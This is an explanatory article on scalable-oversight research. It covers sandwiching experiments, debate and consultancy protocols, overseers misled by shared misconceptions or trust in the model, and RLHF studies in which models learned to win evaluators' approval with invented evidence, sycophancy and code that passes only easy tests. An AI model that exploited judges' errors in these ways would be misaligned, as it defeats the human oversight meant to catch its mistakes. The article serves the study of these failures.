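# Sandwiching Experiments with Misled Overseers

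## Sandwiching, and why shared errors are worse than random ones

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than the people who check its work. Developers train language models largely on human judgments of their answers, and those judgments are useful only if the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, it is hard for a patient to check a diagnosis or for a manager who cannot program to review code.

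Sandwiching is a way to study this problem experimentally. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group oversees the model. The stronger group, or a set of answers already known to be right, supplies the ground truth, which the overseers do not see until they have given their verdicts. Early experiments used overseers who simply lacked knowledge. Later ones have used overseers who lean towards the wrong answer, for example because they hold a false belief or have just read a convincing argument for that answer.

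### Cotra's proposal and the first test

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's first example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had been trained on a lot of medical text and could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, yet when asked for advice it tended to imitate a random internet user. People with less medical knowledge than the model needed a way to get its best advice. Cotra suggested placing the model between a less capable and a more capable group of people, and looking for methods that would let the first group reproduce the second group's judgments. In translation, for instance, people who barely know French would have to bring a model up to the standard that bilingual speakers could reach.

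One commenter on the post objected that the whole problem is people's inability to evaluate outcomes, so training on their feedback will produce things that look good to supervisors but aren't. Cotra agreed that this was a major danger and endorsed the commenter's condition that the experts be "completely and totally absent from the training process". Otherwise the experts' knowledge influences the method, and a success proves little about cases where there are no experts to ask.

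The AI company Anthropic published the first test in November 2022. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) simplified Cotra's design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five, so they had to rely on the model for most of the story's content.

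Ten people took part, five on each task, and each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. A reset button let participants wipe its memory and ask again, which was useful when they suspected it of standing by an earlier mistake. Accuracy, in percent, came out as follows:

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
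|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Participants alone, weighted majority vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model through an ordinary chat window beat both people alone and the model alone by about ten points or more. Bowman and colleagues themselves list most of the reasons for caution. They left out one participant per task who did too well unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) to count as a non-expert. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which no real overseer of a superior system would get. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later reanalysed the data and concluded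 that knowledge the participants had and the model lacked probably accounts for some of the gain.

The most instructive item in the paper is a question that the participant got wrong. It asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologists Lewin, Lippitt and White. The correct answer is authoritarian. The participant used a tactic that others had recommended, putting the options to the model as separate true-or-false questions in fresh conversations. The model answered in one conversation that democratic leadership had been the most productive, and in another that authoritarian leadership had not been. The participant chose "democratic". Repeating a question in fresh conversations will reveal inconsistent answers, but this model was wrong in much the same direction each time.

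The voting results may show the same problem on a larger scale. Bowman and colleagues combined participants' answers by multiplying the probabilities each person assigned to each option, which makes sense if the participants err independently. On the 84 MMLU questions where the combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the group was right 81% of the time. Some of that gap comes from individual overconfidence. But four people who consulted the same model may also have picked up the same mistake, which multiplying would count four times. The published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

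### Debate, consultancy and human feedback

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which overseers reach a verdict with AI help. The simplest is chatting with a model. The best-known alternative is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge decides which answer is right. Recchia and colleagues point out that debate works only if true arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge.

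In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues to the judge for one answer, with no opponent. Experimenters usually assign it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people ordinarily use a chatbot. Researchers mostly use both as baselines for debate to beat.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts how well people would like an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward while staying fairly close to its original behaviour. Scalable oversight matters so much here because the raters' mistakes pass into the reward.

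### Five judges with and without a misconception

Overseers make mistakes under any protocol. A great deal depends on whether they make the same ones. Random errors are independent of one another and point in no particular direction, and the standard remedy is to ask more people. Suppose five judges answer questions with two options, each judge is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, and the binomial formula gives the probability:

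10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three judges are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. A panel of five mediocre judges is fairly good, with the right answer about 84% of the time.

Now give the judges a misconception, a false belief that they held before they saw any AI output, and let it bear on 30% of the questions. On those questions each judge is right only 20% of the time. To keep the average at 70%, each must be right about 91.4% of the time on the rest, since 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.914 = 0.70. Seen one at a time, these judges are exactly as accurate as before, and they still make up their minds separately. All they share is the pull towards the wrong answer. On the misconceived questions the majority is right with probability

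10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.058

and on the others with probability

10 × 0.914³ × 0.086² + 5 × 0.914⁴ × 0.086 + 0.914⁵ = 0.056 + 0.299 + 0.639 = 0.994

Weighted by 30% and 70%, that comes to about 0.71. The vote has gained one point where it used to gain fourteen, and on the questions where the judges most needed help it has cut their accuracy from 20% to about 6%. A bigger panel does not help:

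| Judges | Independent errors | With misconception, all questions | With misconception, misconceived questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 71.7% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 70.3% | 1.2% |

As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if the judges' errors are independent, but settles at 70% if they share the misconception, because the panel then gets every question the misconception affects wrong and the rest right. An error is systematic when adding more judgments does not cancel it. Systematic errors can also arise without a false belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how raters' working conditions could shift all their judgments the same way. The 70% figure assumes that every judge has the same misconception, and a more mixed panel would do better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) have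 since tried juries of people and of language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### What training does with a shared error

A vote takes the answers as they come. Training changes the answers, and it changes them towards whatever the judges reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The usual reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), such that the probability of a rater preferring y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If training then optimises that score perfectly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

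(old probability of y) × e^(β·r(y))

where β measures how hard the training pushes. With just two possible answers, the odds of the wrong one get multiplied by e raised to β times its lead in reward.

We can apply this formula to the judges from the last example. Suppose they compare a right answer with a wrong one, and prefer the right one 20% of the time on misconceived questions and 91.4% of the time on the rest. On a misconceived question, the wrong answer then leads by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4. Suppose also that the model starts out right 80% of the time on both kinds of question, so the odds of a wrong answer are 1 to 4. On the misconceived questions, training at β = 1 multiplies those odds by 4, and the model is right 50% of the time. At β = 2 it multiplies them by 16, and the model is right 20% of the time. Accuracy on the other questions rises to 97.7% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 2. Overall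 accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, then falls to 76%. A developer who stopped at β = 1 and looked only at overall accuracy would report an improvement, though the model had become much worse on the questions where the judges were misled.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, which real training lacks, but they also checked its main prediction. They took factual questions in which a user voices a wrong belief, produced 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers earned more reward on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, the selected answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on those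 prompts and less often on the others. The experiment starts from finished reward models, so only the theory supports the earlier step, in which biased raters lead to biased reward.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested random and systematic errors separately. They trained two small models on arithmetic with an automatic checker instead of human raters, which let them choose which errors to introduce. With a perfect checker, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Flipping the checker's verdicts at random slowed learning but hardly changed the models' final accuracy. Systematically rejecting right answers also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. This held even when the checker rejected everything in English.

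Systematically accepting wrong answers did more harm than random errors. When the checker passed any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below the normal level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models had learned to write imitation Python code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviour that comes with the rewarded word, since "Certainly" tends to open a normal worked solution, whereas imitation code replaces the arithmetic.

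They also found that the checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much it would harm training. One flawed checker accepted answers close to the truth on either side. Another accepted only those on one side, so it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse. These were hand-made flaws in a simple arithmetic task, and human raters surely err in more complicated ways. Still, the reason wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections seems general. A model gains nothing by continuing to give answers that a judge wrongly rejects, while a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns as much reward as a right one and is often easier to produce. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds that a consistent error in the feedback lets simple habits such as sycophancy earn reward across a large share of the training data. Researchers call it judge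 hacking when a system wins a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors.

### Where experimenters get misled overseers

The most direct method is to recruit people who already hold the belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did this with COVID-19, hiring judges online who held either mainstream or sceptical views. The main advantage of this method is that the beliefs are real. But experimenters can't assign them at random, so the sceptics may differ from the other judges in other ways. A belief about the general topic may also have only a weak effect on how judges answer the questions in the experiment. Before seeing any debate, sceptical judges assessed 62.0% of the claims correctly, compared with 64.2% for mainstream judges.

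Instructing a language model to hold the belief gives a much sharper contrast. Carro and colleagues wrote a true or a false general belief into the standing instructions of their AI judges. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the right statement about 85% of the time with no such instruction, 91% with the true belief and 13% with the false one. This method lets experimenters assign beliefs at will and run thousands of trials, but it is less clear what the trials measure. The model had the right answer available and suppressed it on instruction, whereas a person with a misconception has no right answer to suppress. An argument that doesn't change the model's judgment may have failed because the model was following its instructions.

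A third option is to program the flaw into the overseer, as Egashira and colleagues did with their trigger words. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward hacking* (2025) goes further and trains the overseen model to earn high reward from a flawed overseer and low reward from a reference overseer without the flaw. A protocol that still yields good work after this training has passed a harder test than ordinary sandwiching. When the flaw is programmed, the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong with the overseer, which is never true of people, but must guess which flaws matter.

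Finally, an experimenter can start with ordinary overseers and mislead them during the task, for example with a persuasive wrong argument or code that only looks correct. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 AI judges wrong answers to assess, some with an explanation and some without. This method doesn't require a prior belief, so it tests something that could happen to any overseer.

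### What overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy averages over questions and judges, so it can hide a shared error that affects only some of them. Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges show this. Across all the Claude Sonnet 4 judges with an instructed belief, consultancy moved accuracy from 51.5% to 48%, and debate moved it from 52.3% to 50.8%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the two protocols look alike on this measure. But consultancy weakened the judges' instructed beliefs, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% among those with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% among those with the false belief. Debate strengthened the beliefs, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% among judges with the true belief and falling from 13% to 8% among those with the false belief.

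The first thing to look for in an experiment of this kind is therefore accuracy on the misled subset alone, either the misled judges or the questions subject to misconceptions. Counting changes of mind also helps. A correction is a change from a wrong judgment to a right one, and a harmful reversal is the opposite. The change in accuracy equals corrections minus harmful reversals, each as a share of all judgments, so a protocol that corrects 20 judges in a hundred and misleads 20 others shows no change in accuracy. In the consultancy case above, the drop from 92% to 75% means there were at least 17 harmful reversals for every hundred judges who began with the true belief.

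The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that overseers accept as right. It matters most when the system is usually correct, because that is when accuracy most overstates an overseer's skill. An overseer who approves everything from a system that is right 90% of the time scores 90%, with a false positive rate of 100%. The false positive rate is also the measure most relevant to training, because accepting wrong answers did much more damage than rejecting right ones in the arithmetic experiments. Among the 14 judges who saw explanations, a plain plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and one written to persuade lowered it by 12.5. Judges accepted 36 to 39% of the answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" without an explanation once a plausible one was added, compared with 10% when the added text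 did not support the answer.

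## Evaluators who expect the system to be right

An overseer with no false beliefs about medicine or law can still be biased towards a wrong answer because they know the system is usually right. Psychologists call it automation bias when people assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. In oversight, the first easily leads to the second, because a person who trusts the model adopts its answer and then favours evidence that supports it. The resulting errors are systematic, since everyone who trusts the model is drawn to the same mistakes.

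Recchia and colleagues looked for this effect in two experiments and in a reanalysis of Anthropic's sandwiching data. They released a preprint in July 2025 and presented a revised version at the AAAI conference in 2026. Participants in both experiments knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is roughly what anyone knows when checking a good system's work.

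### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts to examine why people chatting with a model did better than either the model alone or the same people working alone. Bowman and colleagues had pointed to participants' tactics for questioning the model. If those tactics produced the gain, more questioning should go with better answers. The reanalysis found the opposite on MMLU, the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent no messages, and worse when they had reset the conversation at least once. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

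Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simpler rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people also talk longer about harder questions. But conversation length made no difference on QuALITY, which fits the suggestion because participants couldn't know the plot of a story they hadn't read.

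Some arithmetic makes the suggestion more convincing. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share k of the MMLU questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Unaided accuracy was 57.2%, so k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, which makes k about 0.43. The model alone was also right 57.2% of the time. A participant who answers the known questions and copies the model on the others would then score

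0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

The participants scored 75.4%. The calculation somewhat overstates the rule's accuracy, since it assumes that the model does as well on questions the person doesn't know as on the others, and obscure questions are probably hard for both. Cross-examination may have made up the difference. But participants could have gained 18 points without ever catching the model in a mistake by questioning it.

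The same algebra shows why the rule stops being useful for oversight as the model improves. The pair beats the model by k × (1 − m), where m is the model's accuracy on the questions that the person knows. With the figures above, the gain is 18 points. It falls to 2 points if m rises to 95%, and to zero when the model knows everything the person knows. On the questions that the person doesn't know, the rule accepts every wrong answer at any value of m.

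### Reading both sides first

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few people know anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and grammar in Lojban, a constructed language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one per subject. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants first gave a probability for each option, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final probability. They received written advice on the tactics that had succeeded in the Anthropic study. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This was a very short form of debate, and earlier psychological research had found that considering the opposite view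 reduces confirmation bias.

Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards, which was still significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, and only the second group was significantly below the model. Recchia and colleagues point out that such shortfalls are common. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that when an AI system outperforms people, the two together usually do worse than the system alone.

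Of the participants' 768 answers, 192 were to questions the model had got wrong, and participants got 72 of these right. Since they were right 71% of the time overall, they must have got about 473 of the other 576 right. Compared with copying the model every time, they gained 72 correct answers and lost about 103.

The 72 successes are less impressive when broken down by cause. In 20 of these conversations, the model gave the right answer this time. Another 12 resulted from slips, luck, outside help or prior knowledge. In the remaining 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together an answer from what the model told them, or did both. Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

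Reading both arguments did make people follow the model less. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about 2.9 at 95%, so they show the difference between fairly sure and almost certain better than percentages do. People who had seen both arguments moved 1.07 towards the model's answer on average, and the others moved 1.60. Someone who began at 50% would therefore end at 74% instead of 83%.

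On the questions where the model had been wrong, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the AAAI version calls the whole experiment preliminary and gives only the overall figures. A gain on the questions that matter can coexist with no significant gain overall, because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so any improvement there shrinks to a quarter of its size in the total. If the whole difference between 69% and 73% came from those questions, accuracy on them would have risen by 16 points. With 384 answers per group, the overall difference of 4 points is not much more than its standard error of about 3.

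Doubting the model can also make evaluators' judgments worse. The two arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, but there was no sign that they made people better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When the model is right three times out of four, losing one point of accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of three points on its wrong ones. When it is right nine times out of ten, the same loss cancels a gain of nine points. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss on the right answers, but readers of both arguments gave worse probabilities overall. Their Brier score (a squared error, so lower is better) was 0.376, against 0.329 for the other group, which had trusted the model more when the model was usually right.

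### Twenty minutes of research

The participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. The main experiment removed both limits. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain at $17.50 a question, and each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same subjects, but the Lojban ones now asked which of two translations was better. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, gave a second probability, searched the web for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems, and gave a third. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48.

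The control group saw only GPT-4's answer. The intervention group also saw six questions GPT-4 had written, whose answers might reveal whether it was right. For one Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the first suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the word that GPT-4 had taken to mean "cry".

The suggestions did not help. The intervention group was right 73% of the time and the control group 74%, about what either group would have scored by copying GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves. In the first, the intervention group did significantly worse (72% against 74%). In the second, which had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for each right answer, the groups did not differ significantly. Across both waves, the suggestions made people move less far towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but made no difference to how far they moved when it was wrong.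 Subject experts later reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Among the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Recchia and colleagues found that participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answer as they researched it, whether it was right or wrong, though less so when it was wrong. The bonus did not prevent this. Across all questions, participants in the control group roughly doubled the odds they gave to the right answer between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their searches. But GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so the same thing would happen if they had only become surer of GPT-4.

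In their notes, many participants treated a failure to find anything against GPT-4's answer as support for it. One wrote of a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another, who could not follow the legal material, leaned towards GPT-4 because "more often than not, AI is correct". Finding no objection is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have exposed a real error. Suppose a person thinks an answer is 75% likely to be correct, and their search would expose a mistake 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing should then raise their confidence to 97%. If the search would expose a mistake only 20% of the time, finding nothing should raise their confidence to just 79%.

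People who weigh evidence correctly should on average become less sure of a wrong answer, though some will become surer by bad luck. The average rise in confidence therefore means something misled the participants. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, and the notes support this explanation. The web pages may also have favored the same wrong answers as GPT-4, which had learned from similar text. To tell the two explanations apart, a large group would have to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

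The preprint reports on a small group of that kind, ten people who worked with web searches alone. They averaged 73%, as good as either main group. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Individual scores in this group had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 in the control group. Ten people outside the random assignment are weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if GPT-4's answers pulled both good and bad researchers towards 75%.

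### What should a protocol have to beat?

The control group in this experiment received open consultancy. Debate researchers have more often compared their protocols with assigned consultancy, where the adviser can't choose which side to argue. One researcher who worked on those experiments has defended using assigned consultancy, arguing that when an adviser is usually right, judges do well just by agreeing, which makes differences between protocols hard to see. Starting everyone at 50% makes it easier to measure how much a protocol adds. But it also gives judges no good reason to trust the adviser, so it can't be used to study how such trust affects them.

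*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that the open form is the stronger baseline, provided that developers train the adviser. The adviser picks an answer and justifies it, a non-expert estimates the probability that the answer is right, and that estimate is the adviser's reward. After training, the adviser's choice counts as the final answer. This should work even with an adviser that wants to deceive, as long as the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one.

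One of Roger's toy models shows why this could even beat debate. In the model, the convincingness of the right answer varies randomly around an average of ε, and that of the wrong answer around −ε, both with standard deviation σ. If ε is a tenth of σ, a judge who compares one argument from each side picks the right answer only about 56% of the time. An adviser trained to maximize average reward argues for the right answer every time, because training averages out the judge's random errors. But it doesn't average out systematic errors. If a shared misconception swaps the two averages, the trained adviser is wrong every time, while the comparing judge is still right 44% of the time.

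Akbir Khan, who had led earlier experiments on debate, objected that there is no reason to expect the true side to be more convincing when a judge hears only one side. One can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate, the judge can compare them. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better with very capable systems, but considered it an open question which tasks this matters for.

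Most experiments with open consultancy leave out the training. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) let an ordinary model choose its side and counted the judge's verdict as the answer. Roger commented that open consultancy was meant to bring out what a model believes, and that one could not expect it to catch the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also used the untrained form. They call it the easier baseline to beat, but in 2026 they still knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as adviser in which a protocol had beaten it.

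Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) reject both baselines in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They argue that when debate beats assigned consultancy, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. They object to open consultancy because its results depend on how honest today's models are. To illustrate this, they imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI system chooses to say. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right side on more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would score above 90% on them without any oversight.

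They conclude that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, and propose the agent score difference:

log(p for the true answer when the AI argues for it) − log(p for the false answer when the AI argues for that)

where p is the probability that the judge gives to the answer. The two values come from separate runs. If the judge gives a truthful adviser 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Such a judge believes every adviser and would score 50% in assigned consultancy, but an adviser trained on those verdicts would still earn more by telling the truth. OpenTrust scores zero, since the judge gives both advisers a probability of 1. A judge with a misconception, who gives the truth 0.3 and the falsehood 0.9, produces a score of −1.10, and training would then favour the falsehood.

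Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with the small model GPT-4o mini as judge. Their variant of the formula is twice the difference between the two probabilities, so the maximum is 2. Debate scored about 1.4. The judge scored 1.24 with no help and 1.23 after reading a one-sided argument. Consultancy in which the judge could ask follow-up questions scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so talking to the adviser made this judge much easier to mislead. The experiment used only one judge model and fairly simple problems. The measure also depends on how well current models argue for a false answer when told to, and a system that training had rewarded for deceiving people may do this better or worse.

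## Wrong answers and programs that look right

The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers accepted many mistakes because they trusted the model. Overseers can also accept mistakes because the answers themselves are convincing. Training on human approval rewards wrong answers that people accept, so the mistakes that remain after training tend to be of this kind. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much harder this makes the overseers' job. They trained small models on stand-ins for human approval, then gave people little time to judge the models' work from before and after the training. The models date from 2023, and other researchers have since disputed part of the result.

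### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues separate three things that a developer might call reward. The first is true correctness, which is whether the answer is right or the program works. This is what developers want. The second is human approval, which is whether a person with limited time judges the output to be right. Developers use this to check their progress. The third is the training proxy, an automatic score that imitates human approval. Developers train on this score because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

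Models often raise a proxy score without getting better at the task. This does limited harm when people can see that the output is bad. An early summarisation system, for example, earned high scores on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries. The problem is more serious if human approval also rises, because the people who should notice it are then being misled.

For questions, the researchers used QuALITY, the short-story test from Anthropic's experiment, but kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. The researchers tried two reward models as proxies. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments in an earlier debate experiment. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose the better of two chatbots' replies.

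For programs, the researchers used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce. No collection of human verdicts was large enough to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot study to see how people check programs. The reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The proxy therefore gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the untrained model's programs passed most often. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

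The later human verdicts support using two easy tests as a proxy for a human reviewer. The proxy's correlation with a reviewer's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two reviewers. True correctness, measured by the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49 with a reviewer's verdict.

### What the evaluators missed

Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers. They had three minutes per question and could look at the story, but didn't have time to read all of it. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups had passed a practice round that removed careless evaluators and people who agreed with everything. On each task, they judged the model's outputs for 250 questions, from before and after training,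 without knowing which version had produced each output. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, proxy from debate judgments | Questions, proxy from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

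Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the false positive rate rose by 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points on questions and by 18.3 on programs.

These figures also show which outputs gained approvals. If correctness stays the same, the rise in approval equals the increase in approved wrong outputs plus the increase in approved right ones, and the rise in errors equals the first increase minus the second. On programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so essentially all the new approvals went to programs that didn't work. On questions with the proxy from debate judgments, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5.

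The students worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Even so, nine of the ten made more mistakes on them, and about three quarters of the people judging answers made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. The samples are fairly small, though. The researchers calculated false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 for each comparison, so each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With ten students, the rise in errors on programs was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

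Evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more relevant and its arguments more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Wrong programs from the untrained programming model usually failed the first test a student tried, while those from the trained model often passed every test the student tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so students relied even more on tests. In one case the trained model's program passed 27% of the APPS tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, yet the student caught only the untrained model's error.

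As a check, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The flawed proxy, rather than training itself, seems to have caused most of the damage.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, online in December 2025 and then at the ICLR 2026 conference. They had planned to build on the experiment and found problems in its code.

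The most important problem concerns the reward models for questions. These scored an argument after reading the question, the two options and the argument itself, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, with almost no way to check whether it was. The model in training also saw little of the story, because the code cut each one to a few hundred tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model in this position cannot learn to be right and can only learn to persuade. When they reran the training with the original code, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

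They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or prompts must therefore have mattered too, although they attribute the whole original effect to the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they retrained the model with only one of the two reward models.

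The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design. They said that real raters often have no time to check a long text, and that a reward model without the story simulates this. They also said that judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the story either, and that shortening long inputs is common in training. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a particular fault, and maintained that nobody had rewarded the model for deceiving people.

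The reply is partly right, since raters do lack information in practice. But the judges in the earlier experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The original paper also called its method a "standard RLHF pipeline", which most readers would take to mean that the model could see what it was being asked about. An appendix table does omit the story from the reward model's inputs, but also from the trained model's, so a reader could not have worked out the difference. The question results are best read as showing what happens when neither the model nor its reward model can tell which answer is true, and they are weak evidence about training in which both can.

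The program results are more reliable because the proxy ran the code, and passing two tests is some evidence that a program is correct. But the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model to check this, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

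Later work supports the general concern but does not replicate the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to over 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false. The study measured how satisfied evaluators were, not how often they accepted wrong answers.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined weak tests more closely, without human evaluators. Zhang trained three small code models on 250 simple Python tasks. One version of each model earned reward for passing the tasks' usual tests, about three per task, and another for passing about a hundred extra ones. In the main model, the usual tests rewarded wrong programs throughout training, inflating the reward by about 8 points. Yet the two versions ended training within 0.2 points of each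 other on new problems. The rewarded errors did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs.

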